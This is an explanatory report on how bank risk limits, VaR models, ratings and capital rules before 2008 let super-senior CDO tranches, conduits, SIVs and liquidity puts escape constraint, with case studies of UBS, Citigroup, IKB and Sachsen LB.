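# Exposures that bank limit systems treated as hedged or riskless before 2008

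## How bank risk limits measured a position, and why top-rated debt barely counted

In the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, several large banks, including UBS, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, built up tens of billions of dollars of securities whose value depended on American home loans. Most of this debt was rated AAA, the highest credit rating. It also used up little or none of the risk limits the banks set for their traders, so traders could build very large holdings before they had to ask for permission. When American house prices fell, the securities lost much of their value. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) puts the eventual write-downs on the main class of these securities at $420 billion, out of $641 billion issued between 1999 and 2007.

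Banks measured their risks and had limits. Much of the trouble came from how they turned a position into the number they compared with a limit.

### The limits on a trading desk

A trading limit is a cap that senior managers put on the risk a desk, a business or the whole bank may take. Supervisors expected every bank to have such limits. The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), a handbook for US bank examiners, makes senior management responsible for having adequate systems to measure risk and suitable limits on risk taking. The Swiss market-risk rules of 2006, which the Swiss financial regulator FINMA publishes, set minimum requirements for a bank that wants to calculate capital with its own model. These include a system of limits, stress tests and backtesting, which means checking the model's forecasts against actual results.

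Banks most often measured a position's risk by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that the position should not exceed over a set period at a set probability. They usually derive it from past prices. A one-day 99% VaR of $12 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $12 million on about one trading day in a hundred, but the figure does not measure how much more. A stress limit caps the loss that a position would suffer in a scenario that risk managers choose in advance, such as a repeat of an earlier crash. A notional limit, the crudest of the three, caps the face value of a position, whatever its measured risk.

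Banks had good reason to prefer VaR to notional limits for daily use. A notional limit treats a billion dollars of three-month government bills the same as a billion dollars of junk bonds, so a cap tight enough for the bonds would restrict trading in bills too much. VaR expresses both as a possible dollar loss, so a bank can add up risks across desks that trade different things and divide one risk budget among them.

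Regulators also relied on VaR. According to the Federal Reserve, the US market risk rule required a bank to base its capital charge for general market risk on its own VaR model, once the Federal Reserve had approved the model. The rule added a charge for risks particular to an issuer, such as default, and a bank could use a VaR model for that too. An asset with a tiny VaR therefore tended to need little capital, and it also took up little room under the bank's internal limit.

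Stress limits can catch losses that VaR misses, because the people who write the scenarios decide how far to depart from the recent past. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on UBS's losses, found that the bank had nonetheless based its stress tests on historical statistics and rejected harsher parameters as unrealistic.

### From a position to a share of the limit

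Limit utilisation is the share of a limit that a position uses up. In simplified form:

utilisation = position size × measured risk per unit ÷ limit

Setting utilisation to 100% and rearranging gives the largest position that the limit allows:

largest position = limit ÷ measured risk per unit

If the measured risk per unit halves, the permitted position doubles. As the measured risk approaches zero, the permitted position grows without bound, so the limit no longer constrains it. A notional limit is the special case in which each dollar of face value always counts as one dollar of risk.

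Suppose a bank holds $50 billion of a AAA security, about the amount of super-senior mortgage debt that UBS held just before the crisis, by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's count. The security's daily volatility (one standard deviation), estimated from past prices, is 0.01%, or $5 million on the whole position. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on only 1% of days, so the one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 × $5 million, or about $12 million. The desk's VaR limit is $50 million. The table compares this position with a more volatile bond, and with the same security under two other treatments.

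| Treatment of a $50 billion position | Measured risk per dollar | Measured risk | Share of limit used | Size at which the limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bond, daily volatility 0.3%; VaR limit $50 million | 0.70% | $349 million | 698% | $7.2 billion |
| AAA security, daily volatility 0.01%; VaR limit $50 million | 0.023% | $12 million | 23% | $215 billion |
| The same AAA security, marked as hedged; VaR limit $50 million | 0 | 0 | 0% | Never |
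| The same AAA security; notional limit $10 billion | 100% | $50 billion | 500% | $10 billion |

The last three rows describe the same security. Real VaR systems are more complicated than the formula because they calculate the risk of a whole portfolio and let gains on some positions offset losses on others, which can make the extra VaR from a new position even smaller.

The result depends on the 0.01% figure, which came from a short, calm period. Hull (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages*, notes that cumulative default rates on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit scores, had been about 5% or less between 1999 and 2006. House prices rose for most of that time, and a borrower in trouble could usually sell or refinance. The recorded price of a security that seldom trades also seldom moves, so its estimated volatility can be low even when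 the security is risky. A one-day VaR makes sense only for something the bank could sell or hedge fairly quickly. After its losses, UBS took its American mortgage exposures out of its daily VaR in its report for the first quarter of 2008 and wrote that VaR was not "an appropriate risk control tool" for positions so hard to sell, according to Risk.net's article *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*.

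### Mortgages, tranches and the super senior

A mortgage-backed security starts with a pool of perhaps a thousand home loans. A separate legal vehicle buys the loans and pays for them by issuing bonds in layers, called tranches. In bad times, the borrowers' repayments go to the top tranche first. The lowest tranche absorbs losses until it has nothing left, then the next one up does, and so on. A tranche's subordination is the share of the pool beneath it, all of which must be lost before the tranche loses anything.

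Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two bonds to show why pooling and tranching make some tranches safer than the loans behind them. Each bond has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A vehicle pools the bonds and issues a junior claim and a senior claim of $1 each. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time, as often as either bond alone. The senior claim's extra safety therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the bonds will not always default together.

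Most of the debt in a typical subprime deal was rated AAA. Hull reports that in one 2006 deal, the Structured Asset Investment Loan Trust, AAA tranches made up 83.25% of the pool, AA tranches 8.2%, A tranches 4.1%, and three BBB tranches together 2.8%. The BBB tranches were near the bottom of the deal and were hard to sell.

Wall Street solved this with the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a vehicle that buys debt securities and funds itself by issuing tranches that absorb losses in a set order. A "mezzanine" CDO bought about a hundred BBB tranches from different mortgage deals and issued new tranches against them. More than half of the new debt was rated AAA. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official US report on the crisis (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011), quotes a banker describing the invention to a conference with the words "we created the investor". Hull estimates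 that with both rounds of tranching, bankers often got close to $90 of AAA debt out of every $100 of subprime mortgages.

The super senior was the CDO tranche that took losses last, after even the other AAA tranches. Bankers and risk managers considered it virtually free of risk, so it paid very little interest and outside investors were not keen to buy it. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS often kept it themselves. Because the interest was so low, holding super seniors was worthwhile only in large amounts. At a hypothetical margin of 0.1 percentage points over funding costs, a desk earns $1 million a year on $1 billion of super seniors and $50 million on $50 billion. Limits that registered almost no risk allowed desks to build large positions.

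### A CDO made of thin slices

How well a thick layer of lower tranches protects a super senior tranche depends on what the CDO holds. For example, a hypothetical CDO might buy one BBB tranche from each of 100 mortgage pools. Each pool contains $1 billion of loans, and its BBB tranche absorbs the losses between 3% and 4% of the pool, so each tranche has a face value of $10 million and the CDO holds $1 billion of them. The CDO's lower tranches absorb its first $400 million of losses, and the super senior tranche is the remaining $600 million.

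If all the pools suffer the same loss, the results are these:

| Loss in every mortgage pool | Loss on each BBB tranche | Loss to the CDO | Loss on the super senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3.4% | 40% | $400 million | 0% |
| 3.5% | 50% | $500 million | 17% |
| 3.7% | 70% | $700 million | 50% |
| 4% | 100% | $1 billion | 100% |

The super senior tranche loses nothing until pool losses exceed 3.4%, and it is worthless once they reach 4%. That gap of 0.6 percentage points is well within the error of any forecast of mortgage losses.

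If the losses are spread differently, so that 35 of the pools lose 10% and the other 65 lose 1%, the average loss is 4.15%, slightly worse than in the table's last row. But only 35 BBB tranches fail, so the CDO loses $350 million and the super senior loses nothing. The holder of the super senior therefore has much more to fear from modest losses in many pools at once than from heavy losses in a few.

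The tranches in real deals were about as thin. In the 2006 trust that Hull describes, the three BBB tranches made up 0.8%, 0.85% and 1.1% of the pool, and they would lose all their principal once pool losses passed 2.40%, 3.25% and 4.35% respectively. Cordell and colleagues put the average pool loss that would wipe out BBB subprime bonds higher, at 8%. But forecasters in early 2007 already expected losses of 3% to 5%. If the bonds failed together, losses of 1.5 to 2.5 times the expected level were enough to wipe out every tranche of a mezzanine CDO. A 2005 Lehman Brothers study, which Cordell and colleagues cite, concluded that the cushions under the BBB bonds seemed to be sized on the assumption that house prices would rise 5% to 8% a year for the life of the deal.

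Whether the pools would in fact fail together was thus the decisive assumption, and Hull isolates it in a single parameter. In a model from Hull's work with Alan White, mortgage *i* in pool *j* defaults if

√(αρ)·M + √((1 − α)ρ)·Mⱼ + √(1 − ρ)·Zᵢⱼ < K

M is a factor common to all mortgages, such as the national housing market. Mⱼ affects only pool *j*, Zᵢⱼ affects only a single loan, and K is a threshold set to yield the expected default rate. The correlation between two loans in the same pool is ρ, and α is the share of that correlation due to the common factor. The pools' default rates are independent when α is zero and identical when α is one.

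Hull then calculates how thick the cushion under a CDO's top tranche must be to earn it a AAA rating, when the CDO is built from BBB tranches that cover pool losses from 4% to 5%. With an expected default rate of 5% and ρ at 0.10, the cushion must be 5.3% of the CDO if α is 0.05, 36.2% if α is 0.5, 66.3% if α is 0.75 and 98.3% if α is 0.95. The hypothetical CDO's 40% cushion would therefore be thick enough at an α of 0.5 but far too thin at 0.75. If the expected default rate rises to 10%, the necessary cushion is 89.7% even at an α of 0.5. In the limiting case, where the BBB tranches are extremely thin and α is one, they either all lose nothing or all lose everything. Slicing them up again then creates no safety, so by Hull's reasoning every tranche of the CDO, including the super senior, should be rated BBB.

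The rating agencies assumed low correlations between the bonds in a CDO. There was a case for this while CDOs held a mix of aircraft leases, credit card debt and mobile home loans, but it grew much weaker after 2002, as subprime bonds took over. The agencies gave better ratings to mortgage deals with a geographical mix, so the deals were already spread across the country. One pool therefore looked much like the next, and combining a hundred of them in a CDO added little diversification. The loans in each deal also tended to date from the same few months. Credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a named debt defaults or suffers specified losses, let several CDOs take on the risk of the same bond, which tied the CDOs' losses more closely together. Cordell and colleagues trace how $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO collateral in this way.

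### What a AAA rating left out

A risk system needs an estimate of how risky each security is. New mortgage CDOs had hardly any price history, so their ratings were the obvious source. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS gave the AAA rating too much weight when assessing super senior tranches, and that the rating fed into the bank's risk measures. Coval and colleagues give two reasons why a AAA rating on a CDO did not carry the same information as a AAA rating on a company.

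A rating expresses how likely a security is to default, or how much its holder should expect to lose. Ratings at the top of the scale have to be precise because the differences between grades are minute. In the historical data that the rating agency Fitch used for corporate bonds, the annual default rate was 0.02% for AAA bonds and only 0.75% for BBB−, the lowest investment grade, with eight grades in between. An agency rating a company has a long record of similar companies to go by, but to rate a CDO tranche it has to estimate default rates, recoveries and correlations for the underlying assets, and the layers of tranching magnify any mistake.

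Coval and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds that each had a 5% chance of default over five years, and a second-round CDO built from the middle tranches of the 40. The second-round CDO resembles a mortgage CDO, which is also made of tranches. Its middle tranche earned a AAA rating. When the bonds' default probability rose from 5% to 7.5%, which would lower the bonds' own rating only slightly, that tranche fell to the BBB range. At 10%, it lost half of its expected payoff. The top tranche kept its AAA rating at 10% but fell to the B range, well below investment grade, at 12.5%. These results are somewhat lenient because the simulation treats defaults in different pools as unrelated, which is equivalent to setting Hull's α to zero.

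The other reason is the timing of defaults, and it would hold even if the agencies had estimated every probability correctly. Two securities can have the same chance of default and fail in very different circumstances. A catastrophe bond fails if, say, a hurricane strikes, which has little to do with the economy. At the opposite extreme, Coval and colleagues describe an option that pays $1 if the stock market ends above a set level and nothing otherwise. If that level is set to match the catastrophe bond's default probability, the option could in principle earn the same rating, but it would default only in a slump.

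A senior CDO tranche resembles the option. In a large pool, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, so only something that hits most borrowers together can cause a loss big enough to reach the senior tranche. Heitfield (2017) likewise argues that pooling and tranching filter out the risks specific to single assets and concentrate those that diversification cannot remove, and that ratings do not distinguish securities that are sensitive to the wider economy from those that are not.

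A hundred AAA companies will not all default in one year, so a bank's limits can assign each a low risk figure and the total will still be tolerable. A hundred super seniors, however, are close to being one large bet that house prices will not fall nationwide. They fail in the same months, when the bank's other assets are losing value and buyers are few. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission adds that the decline can be abrupt, because the tranches beneath a super senior can erode quickly once markets turn.

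How far the rating agencies were at fault differs between the two rounds of tranching. Hull finds the AAA ratings on the original mortgage securities "not totally unreasonable" by the agencies' published criteria, but those on mezzanine CDOs much harder to defend. Griffin and Tang, who are harsher on CDOs, calculate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency they studied had kept to its own model and default standards. Coval and colleagues cite figures showing that, of 30 AAA tranches in mortgage and other asset-backed CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 were later downgraded to junk.

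### Four routes out of a limit

A limit constrains a position only if its formula counts the position at roughly its real size and risk. Before 2008, limits failed to constrain mortgage exposures in four ways.

The simplest way to make top-rated debt barely count was to give it a near-zero risk weight, so that the bank recorded the full position but multiplied it by a number close to zero. UBS treated its super seniors as "VaR neutral", in the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's phrase, so they did not appear in key internal risk reports. Most business lines also had no limit on face value to compensate for this omission. Capital rules had a similar effect. Hull points out that a bank could securitise its mortgages and buy back the resulting tranches, which moved the exposure from its banking book, which holds ordinary loans, to its trading book, where it needed less capital.

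Netting a position against its hedge removed it from the bank's reported exposure. Gross exposure is what a bank holds before subtracting its hedges, and net exposure is what remains afterwards. If a bank insures a $1 billion security and reports only net figures, the security adds nothing to the total. Gorton (2008) describes how holders of CDO tranches often passed on the risk in "negative basis" trades, in which a bank keeps the security and buys protection on it from another firm. A net exposure of zero is correct only if the protection covers the whole loss and the seller can pay. UBS reported some super senior tranches as hedged when the protection covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses.

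According to Gorton, off-balance-sheet vehicles often bought CDO tranches. They raised money by selling short-term debt to outside investors. Because these vehicles were separate legal entities, the securities they owned were not on a bank's own books and did not count toward the limits on its trading positions.

The fourth route was the liquidity put, a bank's commitment to buy a vehicle's short-term debt if investors refused to. Until investors refused, the bank owned none of that debt, and a model that assigned a negligible probability to their refusal also assigned a negligible risk to the commitment. Notional limits could in principle cover such commitments too, and Citigroup did have some limits of this kind, but it set them in the belief that a loss was almost impossible.

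A bank could use more than one of these routes for a single CDO. It could place the super senior tranche in a vehicle that funded it with short-term debt, and promise to buy that debt if investors would not. Neither the tranche nor the promise then used much of any limit, but if investors stopped buying, the exposure returned to the bank at full face value.

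## Conduits and structured investment vehicles before August 2007

Banks moved assets into off-balance-sheet vehicles, most of which funded themselves with asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt secured on a pool of assets. The amount of this paper outstanding in the United States doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it was larger than the market for Treasury bills. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), the fullest study of these vehicles, found that banks kept most of the risk of the assets they had moved off their balance sheets.

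### How a conduit worked

A conduit was a company that a bank, known as the sponsor, set up and managed solely to buy and hold assets. It bought assets that would typically be repaid in three to five years, such as mortgage securities, business loans or customers' unpaid invoices. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. Most of that paper fell due within 30 days, and the conduit repaid it by selling new paper. The assets earned more than the paper cost, and the sponsor took the difference as a fee or a share of the profit.

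The money market funds were willing to lend because of the sponsor's promise, usually a liquidity line, which committed the sponsor to lend to the conduit or buy its assets if the conduit could not sell new paper. The sponsor did not have to pay if the assets were in default, so the line appeared to cover only a mismatch in timing. But the contracts usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments past a set level, and both tend to happen slowly, while the median new piece of paper matured overnight. Investors who heard bad news could therefore stop lending and be repaid in full long before the assets met the definition.

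Suppose a conduit owns $1 billion of AAA securities and has sold $1 billion of commercial paper. The securities' market value falls to $850 million, but the rating agencies have not yet cut their ratings. Investors refuse to buy new paper, so the conduit draws on its liquidity line and the sponsor buys the securities for $1 billion. The investors are repaid in full, and the sponsor loses $150 million on securities it had not previously owned.

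A structured investment vehicle, or SIV, did much the same business as a conduit but with weaker bank backing. Besides commercial paper, it issued longer-term notes and capital notes that no bank guaranteed. It valued its assets at market prices every day or week and kept some that it could sell quickly, which was supposed to make full bank support unnecessary. SIVs had existed since 1988 and had survived several credit scares. Just before the crisis, 36 SIVs held almost $400 billion in assets, according to a passage from the official US crisis report that Crane Data reproduces.

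According to research that Structured Credit Investor published around the start of September 2007, SIVs marked their assets to market, so falling prices could force them to sell. Conduits did not face this risk, but were expected to return to their sponsors' balance sheets.

### Keeping the assets off the balance sheet

Before 2003, American sponsors did not normally have to include a conduit's assets in their own accounts, because the usual test was who held the voting shares, and the sponsor generally did not hold them. The energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts in similar vehicles, went bankrupt in 2001. In January 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, issued an interpretation known as FIN 46, which it revised that December. FIN 46 required whoever held most of a vehicle's risks or rewards to consolidate it, which means adding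 all its assets and debts to their own balance sheet.

Banks found a way around the accounting test of who held most of a conduit's risk. The test used expected loss, the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Highly rated assets had seldom defaulted, so a conduit's expected loss was tiny. A sponsor could sell an outside investor a small "expected loss note", which absorbed losses of about that size, and then leave the conduit off its books.

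Acharya and colleagues cite an industry group's estimate that these notes came to only 0.1% of conduit assets, or $1 million for a $1 billion conduit. If the assets lost $50 million, the noteholder would lose $1 million and the sponsor, through its liquidity line, could be left with the other $49 million. For accounting purposes, however, the noteholder counted as bearing most of the risk. Citibank reported in its annual filing for 2003 that it had restructured two large conduits, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

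The international accounting standards that European banks adopted in the early 2000s required them to consolidate their conduits, but most European regulators continued to treat the conduits' assets as off the balance sheet when they calculated how much capital a bank needed.

### The capital needed for $1 billion of assets

Capital rules gave banks a strong reason to use conduits. Under Basel I, the international accord of 1988, a bank needed capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. For a promise to lend, the calculation had an extra step:

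capital = amount promised × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%

The conversion factor translates a promise into an equivalent loan amount. A factor of zero allows a promise of any size, just as a trading limit based on measured risk allows a position of any size if its measured risk is zero.

American regulators set the factor at 50% for liquidity lines of more than a year and at zero for shorter ones, which a bank could renew indefinitely. In October 2003 the four federal banking agencies proposed a factor of 20% for the short lines. Seven commenters said this was too high, given how little banks had lost on such lines, and six of them suggested 5% to 10%. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), set the factor at 10% and took effect that September.

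| How the bank is exposed to $1 billion of assets | Conversion factor | Capital at a 100% risk weight | Capital for AAA securities (20% weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the assets directly | None needed | $80 million | $16 million |
| Liquidity line of more than a year | 50% | $40 million | $8 million |
| Line of a year or less, before September 2004 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Line of a year or less, after September 2004 | 10% | $8 million | $1.6 million |

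The zero slightly overstates the saving, because most conduits also had a credit guarantee covering 5% to 10% of their assets, and a sponsor that provided it needed full capital for that part. A sponsor that provided a 10% guarantee and a short-term line for the rest, at the 100% risk weight, needed $8 million of capital before the new rule and $15.2 million after it, which was still less than a fifth of the charge for owning the assets.

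The agencies wrote in the rule that a liquidity line exposed a bank to credit risk whatever its term. They also believed banks mostly bought rated assets from conduits at more than market value, which amounted to insuring the investors. To limit this, they denied the low factor to lines that could fund securities rated below investment grade or assets 90 days overdue. A line could still qualify if it funded a mortgage security that had lost 15% of its price but kept its AAA rating.

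The agencies chose 10% partly because it better matched the capital banks already set aside internally for these lines. The charge therefore rested in part on the banks' own estimates of the risk, which came from years in which banks had rarely lost money on a drawn line. The agencies did bar banks from putting the lines under the market-risk rules, which could have let banks use their own VaR models to set the charge.

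The same rule permanently allowed banks to exclude conduit assets from their risk-weighted assets, even when FIN 46 had put those assets on the balance sheet. The exclusion did not apply to the leverage ratio, a cruder test that compares capital with total assets. Expected loss notes solved this problem by keeping conduits off the balance sheet, so that their assets did not count toward total assets.

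Conduits earned too little to cover the cost of holding full capital against them. Acharya and colleagues use figures disclosed by Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon to estimate that conduits brought in revenue of about 0.1% of assets a year, or $1 million on $1 billion. They estimate that holding 8% capital would have cost an extra 0.4%, or $4 million.

### Who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements, and whether conduits passed any risk to outside investors. They collected Moody's reports on every conduit it rated between 2001 and 2009. On 1 January 2007 there were 301 of these, with $1,236 billion of paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored about three-quarters of it. Citigroup was the largest sponsor, with $92.7 billion of paper against $90.9 billion of Tier 1 capital, the regulators' core measure of a bank's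 own funds.

Among 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006, those with low equity relative to total assets tended to have more paper under liquidity lines. Such paper averaged 25% of a bank's equity, and a fall of one standard deviation in the ratio of equity to assets went with an increase equal to about 10% of equity. There was no such link for paper under credit guarantees, which require the sponsor to repay the paper whatever happens to the assets. Liquidity lines protected investors almost as well as credit guarantees, but banks had to hold full capital against the guarantees.

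That comparison is hard to explain unless capital rules mattered. Consistent with this, regulators in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks there sponsored no conduits.

The link with the banks' official Tier 1 ratio was weak and not statistically significant. Acharya and colleagues reply that conduits kept that ratio up. This is plausible, but it makes the result less useful as a test. After the American rule became final, commercial banks' paper under liquidity lines grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, which also suggests that the rule had an effect. But those were boom years for mortgage lending, so the rule may not have caused all the growth.

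The researchers followed the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 until the end of 2008 to find out who lost money. The table gives the results for each type of guarantee.

| Kind of promise | What the sponsor had to do | Paper in July 2007 | Share that entered default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit guarantee | Repay the paper whatever the assets were worth | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity line | Repay unless the assets were in default | $844 billion | 0% |
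| Extendible notes | As for a liquidity line, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| SIV | Support some or all of the commercial paper, but not the other debt | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Overall, investors got full repayment on 97.5% of the paper, and the other 2.5% defaulted. Nobody published the losses on the assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed loss rates of 5% and 15%. At 5%, sponsors would have lost $68 billion and outside investors $1.7 billion; at 15%, sponsors would have lost $204 billion and outside investors $5.2 billion.

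The dollar amounts are thus rough guesses, though 15% may not be extreme. State Street, an American bank with $21.8 billion of conduit assets, announced a loss that the researchers calculate at 22.6% before tax. The split between sponsors and investors is the same at either rate, because it is calculated from the share of paper that defaulted. If anything, the split overstates what holders of the paper lost, since the researchers counted a conduit as defaulted unless they found a statement that it had repaid everyone. But it leaves out losses on the SIVs' longer-term notes and capital notes, which had no guarantee.

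### IKB and Sachsen LB

IKB, a German lender to medium-sized companies, was the first bank that failed to meet its commitments. Its conduit, Rhineland Funding, had invested in securities that included American subprime mortgages. IKB had provided €8.1 billion of liquidity lines to Rhineland and had another €1.2 billion at risk through a structure called Havenrock, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 October 2008 on State aid measure C 10/08* (2009). All €9.3 billion was off its balance sheet, and IKB had made no provision for Rhineland drawing on the lines. The Commission put 30% of IKB's capital at about €662 million. That implies total capital of roughly €2.2 billion, so IKB's commitments were more than four times its capital.

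In July 2007 IKB's managers were still telling investors that Moody's latest possible downgrades affected only a "single digit million" amount of the bank's holdings, according to GlobalCapital's *Fire brigade called to IKB but losses hidden in smoke*. Rhineland then had trouble selling its paper. Deutsche Bank and other lenders cut off IKB's own funding, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, a Yale case study. BaFin, the German banking supervisor, said it would close the bank unless someone took over the Rhineland risk. KfW, a state-owned development bank that held 38% of IKB, agreed to do so over the weekend of 28–29 July, and the German banking associations agreed to share part of the losses. The worst-case estimate of the losses on Rhineland rose from an initial €2.5 billion to €7 billion by the following year, about three times IKB's capital.

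The wider run began on 9 August, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend to each other. By December, outstanding paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. Conduits whose investors had the weakest guarantees lost funding fastest.

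Sachsen LB, a bank owned by the German state of Saxony and its savings banks, had promised far more than IKB relative to its size. Its Dublin subsidiary, which ran its structured investments, had been the group's main source of profit. In August 2007 its conduit Ormond Quay could no longer sell commercial paper and needed up to €17.1 billion. That was more than 19 times the bank's own capital, which was €880 million according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 June 2008 on State aid C 9/08* (2008). Had Sachsen LB owned those assets directly at a 100% risk weight, it would have needed about €1.4 billion of capital for them alone, which was more than it had.

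On 19 August ten other German state banks and DekaBank, which they partly owned, agreed to buy any paper Ormond Quay could not sell. A week later Sachsen LB's owners agreed to sell the bank to a larger state bank, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg. To complete the sale, Saxony had to guarantee up to €2.75 billion of losses, a fifth of its annual budget, on €17.5 billion of investments, according to DW's *EU Approves State Bailout of Germany's SachsenLB Bank* (2008).

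Both banks' contracts had obliged them to provide this money. A limit on the notional amount of liquidity lines, set as a multiple of capital, would have shown the problem years earlier without requiring a forecast of American house prices.

### Citigroup and support beyond the contract

Citigroup ended up giving its SIVs far more support than it had promised. It advised seven SIVs, which held $83 billion of assets at the end of September 2007, and had committed $10 billion of liquidity to them. By 31 October the bank had provided $7.6 billion, according to Shvartsman's *Citigroup Gave Its SIVs $7.6 Bln*.

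In an internal paper of 7 September, Citi (2007), Citigroup's staff had already set out the choice between letting the SIVs wind down and consolidating them. Citi (2007) considered investors in the SIVs' senior debt very unlikely to lose principal, because the assets were of high quality. The staff worried about the bank's customers, because many investors in the SIVs were important clients, some of them in the Middle East, China and Japan, where Citigroup was expanding. These clients often held other banks' SIVs as well. If a Citigroup vehicle failed first, the staff expected that "they would blame us for any losses" on the competitors' products too.

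In December Citigroup took on about $49 billion of the SIVs' assets, after selling others to shrink the vehicles. It said it wanted to protect the senior debt's credit ratings, which Moody's and Standard & Poor's were reviewing (Risk.net, *Citi takes $49bn SIV debt onto balance sheet*). Vikram Pandit, the chief executive, called the commitment "the best outcome for Citi and the SIVs" (Crane Data, *Threat to Money Funds Evaporates; Citi's Pandit Pledges to Back Its SIVs*).

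The total was about $39 billion more than the liquidity Citigroup had committed. The internal paper is good evidence that reputation and client relationships influenced the decision, though it does not prove that they were decisive. The expected cost may also have looked small. Moody's rated 54% of the assets Aaa and 43% Aa, and the bank reported no direct subprime exposure and only $51 million of indirect exposure, according to another Risk.net article, *Citi brings SIVs on to balance sheet*.

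Support that a bank has not promised is harder to capture in a risk limit than a liquidity line. Even a limit on the notional amount of all Citigroup's commitments to its SIVs would have counted only $10 billion. To count the rest, risk managers would have had to judge which vehicles the bank would feel compelled to rescue even without a contractual obligation.

By the end of 2007, Citigroup had also bought $25 billion of commercial paper issued by CDOs. American Banker's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* treats these purchases as entirely separate from the SIVs. In this case the bank had little choice but to buy, because it had sold the paper with liquidity puts.

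## Citigroup's liquidity puts and super-senior holdings, 2003–2007

In 2007 Citigroup had to buy $25 billion of CDO commercial paper from a programme its traders had begun in July 2003. By that autumn the bank also held about $18 billion of super-senior tranches outright. David Bushnell, Citigroup's chief risk officer from 2003 to 2007, testified in April 2010 that the bank wrote down this combined $43 billion by $14.3 billion in the last quarter of 2007 alone. Citigroup had limits on such holdings, and at least one included the liquidity puts at full face value.

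### How the puts worked and how they grew

A CDO normally sold all its tranches, including the top one, as long-term debt. In 2003 Citigroup's CDO desk, then a team of about eight, adopted a structure that Goldman Sachs and the German bank WestLB had pioneered. According to *The CDO Machine*, the CDO funded its top tranche as a conduit did, by selling short-term asset-backed commercial paper, which was cheap to issue. The paper could get top ratings only if somebody promised to buy it if other investors would not.

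Citibank, the group's main commercial bank, promised for an annual fee to buy the paper if investors stopped buying it or if the interest they demanded rose by a set amount. Nestor Dominguez, who co-headed the CDO desk until November 2007, testified that the promise was a 364-day facility that the bank renewed each year. It therefore counted as a short-term commitment, the kind for which the rules required the least capital. Dominguez recalled that once investors stopped buying, the paper turned into a ten-year note paying 0.4 percentage points above Libor, the rate at which banks lent to each other. Citigroup would then own a long-term mortgage investment at a price fixed years earlier.

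Citigroup listed every CDO behind the $43 billion, with its closing date, in sworn written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). The table counts these CDOs by year and leaves out any super seniors that the bank had sold by November 2007.

| Year the CDO closed | CDOs with liquidity puts | CDOs whose super seniors Citigroup held outright |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3 | 0 |
| 2004 | 8 | 2 |
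| 2005 | 5 | 1 |
| 2006 | 1 | 16 |
| 2007 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 17 | 30 |
| Citigroup's exposure, third quarter of 2007 | $25 billion | $18 billion |

The average put covered about $1.5 billion. Three of the seventeen puts backed the Klio CDOs. The manager of those CDOs, an arm of the investment bank Bear Stearns, also ran two hedge funds that collapsed in 2007. The last put on the list dates from 30 March 2006, but Dominguez remembered one as late as December that year.

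Of the 30 CDOs in the right-hand column, 26 closed after the last put. Citigroup stopped promising to buy super seniors and began to accumulate them directly. The timing does not prove that the direct holdings replaced the puts, since some of the later deals came from a different desk. But the bank's exposure to super seniors could still grow under a cap on the puts.

### The return on a $1 billion put

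Dominguez told the commission's staff that Citigroup typically earned annual fees of 0.1% to 0.2% of the put's amount, or $1 million to $2 million on $1 billion, according to their interview summary, *Memorandum for the Record* (2010). Under the capital rule that took effect in September 2004, a put on $1 billion of AAA securities required $1.6 million of capital.

Dividing the fee by the capital gives an annual return of 63% to 125%, before costs and tax. The table compares this with the returns under other treatments of the same tranche.

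| Treatment of a $1 billion super senior | Capital | Return from a fee of $1–2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity put, 20% risk weight | $1.6 million | 63–125% |
| Liquidity put, 100% risk weight | $8 million | 13–25% |
| Owned outright, 20% risk weight | $16 million | 6–13% |

Before September 2004, Citigroup used its own risk models to decide how much capital to hold against the puts. Eleven of the seventeen puts date from 2003 and 2004. At a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing, commission member Byron Georgiou said the capital charge from September 2004 was 0.8%, which corresponds to the 100% risk weight. Even at that rate, the put earned twice as much on the capital held against it as the same tranche did on the balance sheet.

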